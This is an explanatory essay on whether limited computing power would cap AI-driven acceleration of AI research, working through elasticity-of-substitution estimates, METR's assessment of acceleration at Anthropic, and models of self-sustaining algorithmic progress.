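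Suppose computing power and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so research also starts at 1. Computing power then increases tenfold. If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent on *C* and *L* is −1, and research becomes 1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 1.8.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Research with 10 times the computing | With 1,000 times | With no limit on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
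| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, computing power and labour are complements. Extra computers help for a while, but the researchers can't think of enough experiments to use them, and output approaches a ceiling. Above 1, they are substitutes, and a laboratory can keep raising its output by adding only computers. Because the weights are equal, the same numbers apply if the laboratory gets ten times the labour and no more computers.

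Moravec's forecast doesn't require a high *σ*. If better computers only doubled the rate of research, people would still find the programs in half the time. But then a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would shorten the search no more than a roughly hundredfold fall would.

### Why two estimates from the same data disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from what companies bought. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. A company trying to save money should therefore buy much more computing per employee if computers can easily replace researchers, and only slightly more, if any, if they can't. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of wages, prices, headcounts and computing for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek.

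The baseline, one of two analyses, counts computing power in operations and gives *σ* = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, with equal weights, ten times the computing power would give about 4.6 times the research.

The frontier-experiments version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives *σ* = −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, so the paper treats the result as roughly zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra experiments would be useless without extra researchers to run them.

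The two versions give different results because operations got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. As an invented example, if the price of an operation fell to a tenth and the largest model took a hundred times as many operations to train, a full-size experiment would cost ten times as much. In the baseline version, the companies bought far more operations as the price fell, which suggests that computing power could replace labour. In the frontier-experiments version, they kept buying experiments even though the price rose faster than wages, which suggests that the companies could not do without them.

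I don't put much weight on the value near zero. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research computing, so they assumed that every company used one-third as much computing for research as for training every year, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes. The result therefore depends on how headcounts moved with prices, and can't show how companies responded when they were able to run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu say this problem could badly distort the frontier-experiments estimate.

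The baseline estimate uses the same invented ratio. It also ignores the growing size of models, which probably matters because a new method that has to work on a model a hundred times larger than last year's is likely to need more computing power to test properly. The headcounts include people who do no research, and some of the wages are estimates based on job advertisements.

Historical data may not be enough to determine how much computing power speeds up AI research. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. When everything grows at nearly the same pace, it is hard to determine statistically which input produced the improvement.

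Spending gives another rough guide. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input should equal the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would leave about two-thirds for computing if smaller costs are ignored. With *σ* at 1, ten times the computing would then give about 4.6 times the research. But spending reflects what companies believe computing contributes, and part of the money pays for final training rather than research.

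### AI systems that do AI research

By 2026, some of the researchers in these formulas were AIs. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and runs many of their experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides the best outside evidence so far of how this affects the pace of progress.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staff and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as measured by an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

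Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The index covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help its competitors.

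METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that this leaves out experiment compute. He used a formula in which progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45.

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, he argued, a sensible company will also double the computing for experiments, because it has twice as many ideas to test. The extra labour alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.46 and the extra computing alone by 1.37, so together they would double it. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and computing for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to computing, leaving 20% for other factors.

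Tadepalli reasoned about what Anthropic should have done, without figures for what it did. Chips were scarce in 2026, and any that Anthropic used for experiments could not be used to serve customers. If the company added less computing power than his formula recommends, AI deserves more of the credit. And if it bought the extra computing power because AI had given it more ideas to test, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Tadepalli's main point still holds, which is that METR's result is compatible with experiment compute being very important.

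Anthropic's safety policy uses this division in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold requires progress to double for reasons plausibly due to AI and not to more computing or other inputs. She read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Earlier the same week, the company had said in a securities filing only that it might meet the threshold imminently.

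Evidence from the companies' own staff is weaker. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, researchers estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. METR (2026) argued in May that a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic report was poor evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

### Would the acceleration continue without more chips?

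Cunningham and colleagues used that survey figure to ask whether AI was already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating with no extra people or computers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and reasoned as follows:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been growing about threefold a year, so 1% more effort brings about 1% more efficiency.
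2. Making methods 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. For the process to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by more than 1%. That requires about 15% more research effort for each full point.
4. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the middle of 2026. If research became four times as productive over the same period, that is about 9% per point.

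By this calculation the feedback was too weak, even though they considered the fourfold figure an overestimate. But 9% is an average over 16 points. If most of the benefit came with the last few, the current figure could be above 15%, and they think the effect has been growing. So the calculation is reasonable evidence about 2025 but little evidence about the end of 2026.

It also depends on computing for experiments keeping up. Whitfill and Wu worked out what happens if it doesn't, using a second equation:

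rate of improvement in *A* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *R*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *R* is effective research from the earlier formula, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. When *φ* is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

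Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers, so that better algorithms get more labour from the same chips. If *σ* is above 1, progress can explode whenever *φ* + *λ* is above 1, which earlier studies found possible. If *σ* is below 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute limits *R* however many AI researchers there are, and progress explodes only if *φ* is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a *φ* above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves.

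### Cheap labour and scarce experiments

In the 1990s, computing got cheaper every year but researchers did not, so researchers' time was the input likely to run short. AI systems that do research reverse this, because once a program can do a researcher's work, a company can run another copy for the price of the computing. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. AI research now uses computing power for labour as well as experiments, and the two compete for the same chips.

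The elasticities in the table also determine how much more research a company gets if labour becomes almost free. At *σ* = 0.5 and equal weights, a company with a thousand times the labour but the same experiment compute gets only twice the research. According to Tadepalli, one of the people METR interviewed said that code no longer held the work back, but ideas and computing still did.

There is good reason to think that researchers could get around a shortage of computing power. With more labour, they can choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones sooner and learn more from small models. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied needed almost no computation, and AI systems are already good at that kind of work. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. But if Gundlach's group is right that the most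 valuable methods show their benefits only at large scale, small experiments would miss some of them.

According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year. That forecast was for a company still adding chips. OpenAI, for example, had committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's figures. Neither case shows what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

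A company could measure how much labour and computing power speed up its research by giving some of its teams random amounts of each and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, but admit that it would be expensive. AI labour would be cheaper to vary than human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
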